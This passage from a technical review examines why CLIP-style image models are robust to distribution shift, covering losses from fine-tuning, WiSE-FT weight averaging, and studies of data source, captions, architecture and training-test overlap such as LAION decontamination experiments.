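Effective robustness fell much more than accuracy did, because a model with higher ImageNet accuracy is expected to score higher on the other test sets too. It fell even on ImageNetV2, where accuracy rose. On the illustrative line logit(*y*) = logit(*x*) − 0.58, a standard model with 76.2% on ImageNet should score 64.2% on ImageNetV2, and one with 85.4% should score 76.6%. CLIP's ImageNetV2 accuracy rose from 70.1% to 75.9%, so its effective robustness dropped from about +6 points to about −1. The line is accurate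 only to within a point or two, but CLIP had clearly lost its advantage on this test.

A classifier trained on only 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. As the number of images grew, the robustness advantage over ordinary models shrank further.

It is less clear how much of the benefit remained. Radford and colleagues report that it almost entirely disappeared, leaving effective robustness similar to that of the best earlier models. Crabbé and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP models with five architectures and six sets of training data, found that robustness decreased but remained significant in almost all cases. Scores on some tests support Crabbé and colleagues. The adapted CLIP still scored 84.2% on ImageNet-R, far more than one would expect from a standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy.

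The gains fit the comparison with exam preparation, because accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied the procedure used to build ImageNet. Some of what the new classifier learned was probably specific to that procedure. But Radford and colleagues said they did not know whether the classifier had picked up misleading clues, such as typical backgrounds.

Pham and colleagues continued to train BASIC on 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of ImageNet's labelled images, but kept the contrastive loss and used the class names as captions. Accuracy rose on ImageNet and fell on every shifted test except ImageNetV2. In one case, BASIC gained 3 points on ImageNet and lost 8.3 on ImageNet-R. BASIC became less robust without switching from prompts to a separately trained classifier, so that switch cannot be the whole cause. Memorising too small a set of images does not explain the loss either,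 because BASIC became less robust as the set grew. Pham and colleagues caution that their experiment does not prove that ImageNet's labels cause the loss of robustness.

### Averaging the weights

Losing robustness in fine-tuning is a practical problem, because most users want to adapt a model to their own images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple remedy that they call WiSE-FT. They fine-tune CLIP in the usual way and then average each weight with its value before fine-tuning. If θ₀ is the set of original weights and θ₁ the set of fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

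θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.50 becomes 0.45. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original. Here are the top-1 scores of the best CLIP model in Wortsman and colleagues' own tests, all with ImageNet's class names:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Average of the five shifted tests |
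|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 77.7% | 69.1% | 73.4% |
| Only the final classifier trained | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 76.1% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights averaged | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 79.9% | 71.1% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all the weights reduced accuracy on the shifted tests more than training only the final classifier did, especially on ImageNet-A. Averaging raised accuracy above the zero-shot scores on every shifted test and slightly improved ImageNet accuracy.

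Averaging restored less of the effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the same illustrative line gives an effective robustness of about +6 points for the zero-shot model, −1 after fine-tuning and +1 after averaging. A user would probably still prefer the averaged model because it is the most accurate on all six tests.

It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing. Here, fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high at every point on the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues do not have a full explanation for this.

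The case where only the final classifier changes is easier to understand, because averaging its weights is the same as averaging the class scores. Suppose the zero-shot classifier gives a sketch of a mug scores of 9 for "mug" and 4 for "bowl", and the trained one gives it 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, so the combined classifier answers "mug". This works if each classifier has a larger margin between its top two scores on the images it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot classifier had larger margins on shifted images, and the trained one had larger margins on ImageNet.

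Careful fine-tuning alone is a poor substitute for averaging, because ImageNet accuracy does not show how much robustness a model has lost. When a smaller CLIP was fine-tuned with two different step sizes for the weight updates, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests. Averaging made the choice of step size much less important.

Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights also worked for ALIGN and BASIC. For BASIC, it raised average accuracy on the five shifted tests by more than 7 points over the fine-tuned model and added 0.4 points on ImageNet. A vision transformer trained on JFT-300M's class labels rather than captions gained 2.2 points on the shifted tests with α = 0.8 and lost at most 0.2 points on ImageNet. On satellite and wildlife photographs, zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the shifted images, but mixing its weights back in improved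 the fine-tuned models by 3.5 and 6.2 points. The best value of α varies from one test to another, and finding it requires labelled images from the shifted test. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the new images. In their main experiment, that value came within half a point of the best average.

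## Experiments on what made CLIP robust

In 2022, Fang and colleagues separately tested the five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the source of the images accounted for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. Their models were fairly small and inaccurate. Other researchers have since disputed parts of the conclusion, especially the role of architecture and what makes one source better than another.

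### Captions and labels for the same photographs

Testing the effect of captions requires images that have both captions and class labels. Fang and colleagues made such a collection, ImageNet-Captions, by recovering the text that had accompanied ImageNet's photographs on Flickr. The contest's training set does not record where its images came from, but a 2011 release of the full ImageNet collection lists web addresses for 14.2 million images. For each Flickr image in the contest's classes, the team retrieved the title, description and tags. They then removed profane text and any images that were not in the contest's training set, which left 463,622 images. One photograph of a payphone, for example, is titled "A Phone Call at Night" and has tags that include "phone" and "telephone". For 94% of the images, the text contains the class name.

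They trained the same ResNet-50 image encoder on these photographs in two ways, with captions and CLIP's contrastive loss, and with ordinary class labels. The captions gave much lower accuracy on ImageNet, 31.5% compared with 48.7%. To compare robustness at similar accuracy, the team also trained models on random portions of the images. These are some of the top-1 scores:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
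|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |

Fang and colleagues found that caption-trained and label-trained models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. ObjectNet was a partial exception. The caption-trained model scored 9.1%, more than either label-trained model of similar ImageNet accuracy, and smaller caption-trained models had the same advantage of about two points. On a logit scale, which adjusts for the low scores, this is about a fifth of CLIP's advantage over ResNet-101. Captions may have helped a little on ObjectNet, but the two kinds of training also used different optimisers and numbers of passes through the images.

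Because half a million captions might be too few to learn much about language, the team gave the text encoder the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. Replacing the captions with phrases such as "A photo of a payphone" raised accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above training with labels. The additional words in real captions apparently made training harder and brought no clear gain in robustness.

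### Flickr photographs without a language model

Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They used as little language as possible to train a network on YFCC-15M, a collection on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. YFCC-15M contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions.

They started from a vision transformer that Norman Mu and colleagues had trained on the photographs alone with SimCLR. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to match the copies. A simple program then searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. If it found exactly one class, it gave the image that label, and otherwise it discarded the image. It kept 1.7 million images from 953 classes, with between one and 280,351 images per class. They then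 fine-tuned the network on these labels.

The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model with the same type of image encoder, trained on all the photographs and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests, so the language model added almost nothing to robustness.

The photographs made a much larger difference. The ResNet-50 trained on labels for 60% of ImageNet-Captions scored 41.2% on ImageNet but averaged only 14.2% on the five shifted tests, or 17.0% without ImageNet-A. Both collections came from Flickr, but only ImageNet's photographs had been screened by people, who probably favoured standard views.

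The experiment still relied on text, because the labels came from what people had written about their pictures. Fang and colleagues describe this as an indirect benefit of language, since captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled consistently. The simple method also had to be trained carefully. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 15.0% to 32.1% when the network saw all classes equally often, but fell to 27.1% with five passes through the labelled images instead of one.

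### Prompts, loss and number of images

Fang and colleagues tested prompts in more than a hundred experiments with an already trained CLIP model. They varied the number of phrases and synonyms, left the phrases out, and surrounded the class name with random words. Some changes increased effective robustness, but only because they reduced accuracy.

For example, suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on shifted images. On the earlier illustrative line, a standard model with 70% on ImageNet would score 56.6% on the shifted images, so this model's effective robustness is +3.4 points. Replacing half of its answers with random guesses lowers its scores to about 35% and 30%. A standard model with 35% on ImageNet would score only 23.2% on the shifted images, so effective robustness doubles to +6.8 points although the model has become much worse. Fang and colleagues found that the different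 prompts had no more effect than mixing in random guesses.

To test whether the contrastive loss made CLIP robust, they evaluated networks trained on ImageNet images without labels or captions, using SimCLR and related methods. These networks had little or no effective robustness. Masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden patches of an image, did somewhat better but remained far less robust than CLIP, and the team could not explain why.

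To assess the effect of the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied mainly on an earlier finding by Taori, Miller and their collaborators that models trained on a random part of a collection stay on the same line as models trained on all of it. However, none of the experiments behind that finding used anywhere near 400 million images, and in practice a larger web collection usually also contains new kinds of images.

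### Architecture and data on ObjectNet

OpenAI had compared CLIP models that used convolutional image encoders with ones that used transformers, and Fang and colleagues cite its finding that neither the architecture nor the size of the network affected CLIP's effective robustness. The choice of network still affects accuracy. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CLIP model with a medium-sized transformer scores 68.3% on ImageNet and 55.3% on ObjectNet, and one with a large transformer scores 75.5% and 69.9%.

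People can disagree about what caused the progress on ObjectNet because both better networks and training on web images raised scores. With the 42-point loss assumed earlier, AlexNet would score about 15% on ObjectNet and PNASNet-5L about 41%, a gain of 26 points from better architectures and training methods with the same training photographs. The best CLIP model scored 72.3%, another 31 points higher, even though it was less accurate than PNASNet-5L on ImageNet. Better ImageNet networks moved up along the line, while training on web images lifted models above it. The second effect is especially clear in the medium-sized CLIP model, which was eight points less accurate than ResNet-101 on ImageNet but almost 23 points more accurate on ObjectNet.

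Architecture and data are both important reasons why recent systems recognise more of the ObjectNet photographs than AlexNet did. CLIP loses so much less accuracy than an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet score mainly because of its data. Effective robustness measures only this second difference, because it subtracts the gain that usually comes with higher ImageNet accuracy.

Even the total gain cannot always be split into a part due to the network and a part due to the data. In the Big Transfer study, replacing the smallest ImageNet-trained network with the largest added 5.2 points on ObjectNet, and training the smallest network on 300 million images instead added 6.8. Doing both added 27.9 points, 15.9 more than the two separate gains combined.

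Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* that architecture affects robustness too, not data alone. As evidence, they compared VGG-16, from 2014, with VOLO-D5, a much newer attention-based network, both trained only on ImageNet. VGG-16 scored 71.6% on ImageNet and averaged 26.6% on four shifted tests, while VOLO-D5 scored 85.7% and averaged 59.4%.

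But they measured average accuracy on shifted images, which also rises when a network moves along the line. If the line has a slope of one in logits, VOLO's higher ImageNet accuracy alone would raise the average to about 46%. ImageNet-A, one of the four tests, may explain much of the remaining 13 points, because scores on it rise very steeply once a network is better than ResNet-50. Training methods had also changed in the years between the two networks.

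Feuer and colleagues found that transformers were not consistently more robust than convolutional networks. They trained both on JANuS, a collection of images with labels and captions for 100 ImageNet classes. With 2.4 million images, ResNet-50 averaged 70.2% on the shifted tests and a small vision transformer averaged 57.6%. But among more than 650 published models, which included almost twice as many convolutional networks as transformers, transformers made up 60 of the 100 most robust on ImageNet's classes. Feuer and colleagues attribute the difference to transformers' need for more data and to newer, more robust designs.

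### Robustness from 2.4 million images

Most surprisingly, Feuer and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on those 2.4 million labelled images was about as accurate and robust as CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images with captions. Training on a huge number of captioned images is therefore not always necessary for this level of accuracy and robustness.

Results with JANuS, which combines photographs from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, also support the view that the source of the training images matters. A ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million JANuS images averaged 65.5% on the shifted tests. One trained on a similar number of ImageNet images averaged 50.5%, although it was about five points more accurate on ordinary photographs. The comparison is imperfect because all the JANuS images belonged to the 100 classes in the test, while the ImageNet images were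 spread over 1,000. Unlike CLIP, the ResNet-50 could also recognise only the classes it was trained on.

Whether captions or labels produce more robust models seems to depend on the image collection. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, trained networks on web images with either the captions or labels that a program extracted from the captions. On LAION and Conceptual Captions, another collection of web images with alt text, the networks trained with labels were sometimes more robust. On YFCC, they were always less robust than those trained with captions.

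This seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' result on YFCC. One likely reason is that Fang and colleagues first trained their network on all the photographs, including the 89% for which the program found no usable label, whereas networks trained only on the labelled part never learn from the rest. The choice of images also mattered. In one comparison with about two million YFCC images, a caption-trained model averaged 5.4% on shifted images after training on a random sample, and 10.8% after training on images whose captions named an ImageNet class.

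These scores are very low, and Feuer, Joshi and Hegde warn that trends among inaccurate models may not continue at higher accuracy when the loss or the labels change. The warning also applies to Fang and colleagues, whose caption-trained models scored below 40% on ImageNet unless class names replaced the captions. Their results are strong evidence that the captions they tried did not produce CLIP's robustness, but much weaker evidence that better captions could not help a larger model. Santurkar and colleagues found that training on a sufficiently large collection with descriptive, consistent captions could give better features than training on the images alone.

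Captions can also teach some classes much better than others. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model on 10 million YFCC images after removing every image whose caption named an ImageNet class. From the remaining captions, the model still learned to identify 32.9% of images from the 100 varied classes, but only 3.4% from 100 breeds of dog. When the training data included captions that named the classes, the scores were 74.1% and 8.6%.

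### Choosing and mixing web images

"Varied data" is too vague an explanation, because collections can vary in many ways. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 encoders on six sources, using at most 15 million images from each: Flickr photographs from YFCC, web pages from LAION, Conceptual Captions, Reddit posts, stock pictures from Shutterstock, and Wikipedia.

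No source was best on every test. Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and Shutterstock was best on sketches. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock all did well on renditions. On ImageNetV2, all six sources followed the same line. Reddit may have led on ObjectNet because its posts were mostly photographs, many probably taken at home, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

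A CLIP model trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION was less robust than a model trained on 15 million images from the better source, and more robust than one trained on 15 million from the worse source. Training on all 30 million images also gave intermediate robustness, as did averaging the outputs of separately trained models. Changing the proportions of the mixture moved its robustness gradually from one source's level to the other's. A mixture was therefore less robust on each test than the best single source for that test, though someone who doesn't know what images a model will be used on might still prefer it to a source that does badly on some of them.

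Larger models also show the effect of how researchers select web images. Tschannen and colleagues list zero-shot scores for several models with large vision transformers, all of which receive an image as 256 patches:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 74.0% | 66.4% |
| CLIP | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.2% | 74.6% |
| SigLIP | 80.5% | 77.9% |
| DFN | 82.2% | 74.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.5% | 83.0% |

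A filter network fine-tuned on ImageNet and two other collections selected the web images used to train DFN. DFN is three points better than MetaCLIP on ImageNet but no better on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy as DFN and scores eight points higher on ObjectNet. The models also differ in their training methods, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect this pattern if the filter tended to select images that look like ImageNet's.

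### Quantity and variety in fine-tuned models

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the quantity of pretraining data mattered more than its variety, which at first seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. They pretrained networks on various collections, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, and tested them on photographs from cameras in other places.

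Pretraining on fewer images made the fine-tuned models less robust. With 5,000 images, they were about as robust as networks without any pretraining, but 25,000 gave a clear improvement. With the total held constant, it made no difference whether the images came from a few classes or from four times as many. It also made no difference whether a class such as "dog" contained four subclasses or twelve. Networks pretrained only on objects became as robust at recognising animals as networks pretrained only on animals.

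More detailed labels improved robustness somewhat. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 reduced it slightly and merging them into 17 reduced it further, though pretraining with even five very broad classes was better than no pretraining. With 150,000 images, photorealistic computer-generated images worked as well as real photographs, while abstract fractal patterns helped much less.

The disagreement with Fang and colleagues is smaller than it seems. They set aside only the number of images from which a model learns the task itself. Ramanujan and colleagues varied an earlier stage of training, then fine-tuned every model on the same animal photographs. They also varied diversity mostly within ImageNet or within iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and did not compare either with anything like the whole web.

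Adding more pretraining images also stopped improving robustness at some point. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million images fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million. Fine-tuning may have removed whatever extra robustness CLIP had, as it largely did in OpenAI's experiment with ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to other tasks. For some satellite photographs, pretraining does not make fine-tuned models more robust.

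### Web images without text

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, provided a much larger test of the role of text. Its model learned from images without captions or class labels. A "student" network receives parts of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives more of it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from it.

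Most of the images came from a pool of about 17 billion from public Instagram posts. The team grouped similar images and drew evenly from the groups to keep common subjects from dominating, which gave a set of 1.7 billion. They added some public datasets and images resembling those in selected smaller collections. ImageNet's photographs, without their labels, filled 10% of the training batches.

They compared DINOv3 with two models trained with text. The largest Perception Encoder, also from Meta, learned from 5.4 billion images with alt text and later from 22 million captioned videos. SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind, used 10 billion images with alt text. For all of them, Siméoni and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's labels. The table also includes two earlier image-only models, DINOv2 and Web-DINO:

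| Model | Text in training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3% | 80.2% | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1% | 78.6% | 92.2% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4% | 79.0% | 91.1% | 86.9% |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3% | 66.4% | 81.1% | 81.7% |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 71.6% |

DINOv3 came within about two points of the Perception Encoder on all three shifted tests and did better than SigLIP 2 on two of them. This is strong evidence that a model can learn robust image features without text. However, the last fifth of SigLIP 2's training added image-only methods similar to DINOv3's, so it is not a pure example of training with text.

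DINOv3 also had far more weights than the Perception Encoder, 6.7 billion compared with 1.9 billion. Smaller versions with about 300 million weights each allow a fairer comparison, and the three models scored between 74.8% and 75.0% on ObjectNet. The small DINOv3 was trained to imitate the large one, so it still benefited from it indirectly.

Web-DINO has about as many weights as DINOv3 but learned from less carefully selected web images. DINOv3's lead of 9 points on ObjectNet and 15 on ImageNet-R may come partly from image selection, though the training methods also differ. In a shorter experiment, Siméoni and colleagues changed only the selection. A model trained on their full mixture scored 72.8% on ObjectNet, compared with 70.3% for one trained on images taken directly from the pool. Drawing evenly from groups of similar images added 2.0 points on ObjectNet and 0.6 on ImageNet, while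 choosing images that resembled the smaller collections added 0.4 on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet.

Another comparison kept the architecture fixed. The developers of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had trained it on labels from the full ImageNet collection. Siméoni and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate DINOv3. At 256 by 256 pixels, their large version was slightly less accurate than the original on ImageNet with corrected labels (88.9% versus 89.6%). It was far more accurate on renditions (81.3% versus 58.4%), but only a little more accurate on ObjectNet (59.3% versus 55.0%). A convolutional network can therefore acquire much of a web-trained transformer's robustness, although the gain depends heavily on the test, and learning by imitation may itself have contributed.

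Text had a clearer advantage in building the classifier. The scores in the table above come from classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, and training on those labels had already made CLIP less robust. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much better scores on shifted test sets when the classifier is built from only the class names. This zero-shot classifier scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 3.9 points lower than the linear classifier, and 88.2% on ObjectNet, 8.0 points higher.

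DINOv3 alone cannot use class names, so Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder to match the features of its 300-million-weight version. Together, the two models scored 80.5% on ObjectNet without labelled examples, well above the original CLIP's 72.3% but about four points below SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder at the same size. Text was hardly necessary for learning robust features, but it let models name objects without learning from ImageNet's typical photographs.

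Newer image encoders build on both approaches. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes small encoders trained on DINOv3's images, again with 10% of the batches from ImageNet. *RADIO1D* (2026) still treats SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as the two popular specialists, and notes that DINOv3 is weaker at reading text in images. Researchers increasingly compare encoders by connecting them to language models. For example, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well the combined systems answer questions about images and write captions. This ranking also depends on the language model, so it cannot replace a test on ObjectNet.

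### Better training on the same images

Bolya and colleagues challenge the idea that only data matter. They started with a standard CLIP model, kept the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs and the same amount of computation, and improved the training one step at a time. They measured ImageNet accuracy and the average over six tests, which were ImageNet itself and the five shifted ones:

| Change | ImageNet, in points | Average of six tests, in points |
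|---|---|---|
| Batches twice as large | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Different optimiser and larger steps | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Larger images at the end of training | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Better encoding of patch positions | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Attention to combine the patches | +0.3 | +0.9 |

Stronger cropping and changes to brightness and colour then raised the average by 0.7 points and the ObjectNet score by 2.4. Bolya and colleagues concluded that ImageNet accuracy depends more on data, while better training can improve robustness.

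The five changes in the table together add 2.1 points on ImageNet and 5.0 on the average, or about 5.6 on the shifted tests alone. Larger models show a similar pattern. Between the medium-sized and large Perception Encoders, ImageNet accuracy rises by 5.1 points and average accuracy on the shifted tests by 11.9. At that rate, a 2.1-point gain on ImageNet would bring about 4.9 points on the shifted tests. Most of the improvement from better training therefore appears to fall along the line that web-trained models already follow, with perhaps a small gain above it.

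## Whether the robustness tests are still new to web-trained models

CLIP beat a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy by 51 points on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of objects, and by 35 points on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet contains few such images, but drawings are common on the web, so CLIP's training data may include many similar pictures. If so, its high scores are not evidence that it can handle kinds of image missing from its training data.

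OpenAI did not release CLIP's training images, so researchers have studied this objection with LAION, the public collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION for near copies of the test images. LAION had near copies of 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 images, or 3.1%, while ImageNet's training set had near copies of only 18. This overlap is far too small to explain a 35-point lead.

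A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training images, even loosely. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches least similar to those images and up to 69% of those with near copies in the training set. But sketches that resemble many web images may also be more conventional and therefore easier, so this correlation alone does not prove that familiarity raised the scores.

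### Two kinds of ordinary images as the reference

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Researchers normally measure ordinary accuracy on ImageNet for every model. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that this choice can decide which models look more robust. They used ImageNetV2 to test networks trained on ImageNet and CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the collection of Flickr photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on other YFCC photographs.

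Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each source of training data. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so they searched the accompanying text for ImageNet's class names and kept 50 images per class, which they left out of training. The LAION test has 20,400 images in 408 classes. If a model's accuracy is *x* on ImageNet and *y* on the web test, its expected accuracy β on shifted images follows from

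logit(β) = *w*₁ logit(*x*) + *w*₂ logit(*y*) + *b*

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* come from fitting a flat plane to the results of many models.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and *b* is −0.5. An ImageNet-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the web test, and a web-trained model scores 50% on ImageNet and 70% on the web test. The formula predicts 48.1% on the shifted images for both. If both score 48.1%, neither is more robust than expected. But if ImageNet were the only reference, the web-trained model would look much more robust, because it matches the other model on the shifted images despite scoring 20 points lower on ImageNet.

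The results with real models were similar. Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION images, or on mixtures of the two. These are the average values of effective robustness in percentage points:

| Test | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
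| ImageNetV2 | −1.21 | +1.42 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | +9.48 | −0.54 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | +8.71 | −0.72 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +4.24 | +1.14 | +1.77 |
| Average | −5.05 | +5.96 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The LAION models' average lead over the ImageNet models shrank from 11 points to almost nothing, and on ObjectNet from 6.1 points to 0.6. For YFCC models, average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. Adding a second reference cannot worsen the fit, but the improvement here was unusually large. On ImageNet-R, *r*² rose from 0.22 to 0.98.

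Shi and colleagues also tested a published CLIP model trained on all of LAION-400M. Its average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, though 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. LAION-400M probably included the web test's images, which would raise the model's accuracy on that test and make it look less robust than it is. Shi and colleagues had kept those images out of their own 15 million training images.

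They concluded that CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary classifiers. However, a test drawn from LAION presumably contains drawings, as LAION itself does. A high score on it then partly reflects skill with drawings, which raises the score that the formula predicts for the renditions in ImageNet-R. The new measure shows that CLIP does about as well on renditions as its accuracy on images like its training data predicts. CLIP's lead in accuracy is unchanged, and someone who needs a program to recognise sketches would still choose it.

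The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used on models with private training data. It can't identify which training images produced the lead, either. To find that out, researchers have to remove images and train again.

### Removing the closest web images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues carried out such an experiment in 2023. They removed duplicates from LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. They then used an existing CLIP model's features to measure how similar the training and test images were, on a scale where 1 means identical features.

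The closest ImageNet photograph set the limit for each test image. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, they removed every web image with a higher similarity to that sketch. Afterwards the web collection was no closer to the test than ImageNet was. For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant removing 8.3 million images, about 4% of the collection. They trained a new CLIP model on each reduced collection and measured its zero-shot accuracy:

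| Web images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| 8.3 million, too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| 5.7 million, too close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| 0.3 million, too close to ObjectNet | 68.8% | 50.1% | 72.8% | 43.7% |
| 12.4 million, too close to any of six tests | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

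Removing the images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would score about 14%. The removed images therefore account for roughly 5 points of the 36-point lead over such a model.

ObjectNet accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. There was little to remove, because LAION was hardly closer to ObjectNet's photographs than ImageNet was, and neither collection had a near copy of any of them. Near copies therefore cannot explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet. Adding ImageNet's photographs to the web images had raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%, but ObjectNet accuracy fell from 44.8% to 44.0%.

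Web images also contributed very unequally to the test scores. A model trained on the 100 million images closest to the six tests averaged 50.7% on them, the same as a model trained on all 200 million, though the more distant half may well have helped with other tasks. Removing the images closest to ImageNet's tests sometimes improved accuracy on handwritten digits and house numbers.

The similarity scores depend on CLIP's own features, so the procedure may have missed some close images, although a larger CLIP model gave similar scores. A more serious limitation is that the procedure removed individual images rather than a whole style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data.

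### Training without drawings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines the remaining drawings. It calls the problem domain contamination, meaning that the training data contain images in the same style as a test meant to show unseen styles. A network can learn from a sketch of a cat how pencil lines correspond to ears and fur, even when the test sketch is of a dog and not a copy.

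To find such images, one researcher sorted 19,000 random LAION images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by whether they preserved fine surface texture. A photograph with a watermark counted as a photograph, and a tattoo on a clearly visible arm was ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set them strictly, so that 98% of the images they selected from a validation set were correct. The classifiers therefore miss many images, and the counts are lower bounds. At least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. In the 2023 collection that excluded images too close to any of the six tests, at least 6.4% were still renditions, or about 12 million images.

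The researchers then selected 57 million LAION images that the classifier confidently judged to be photographs and trained a CLIP model on these alone. For comparison, they trained the same model on 57 million random LAION images, and on a mixture in which 13 million renditions replaced as many photographs. They averaged the results over five tests with photographs, including ObjectNet, and seven with renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The tests were not pure either. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images checked by hand, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The last two columns give accuracy after a classifier had removed such images:

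| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |

On the cleaned tests, the model trained only on photographs recognised fewer than half as many renditions as the model trained on random web images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also fell, bringing it much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

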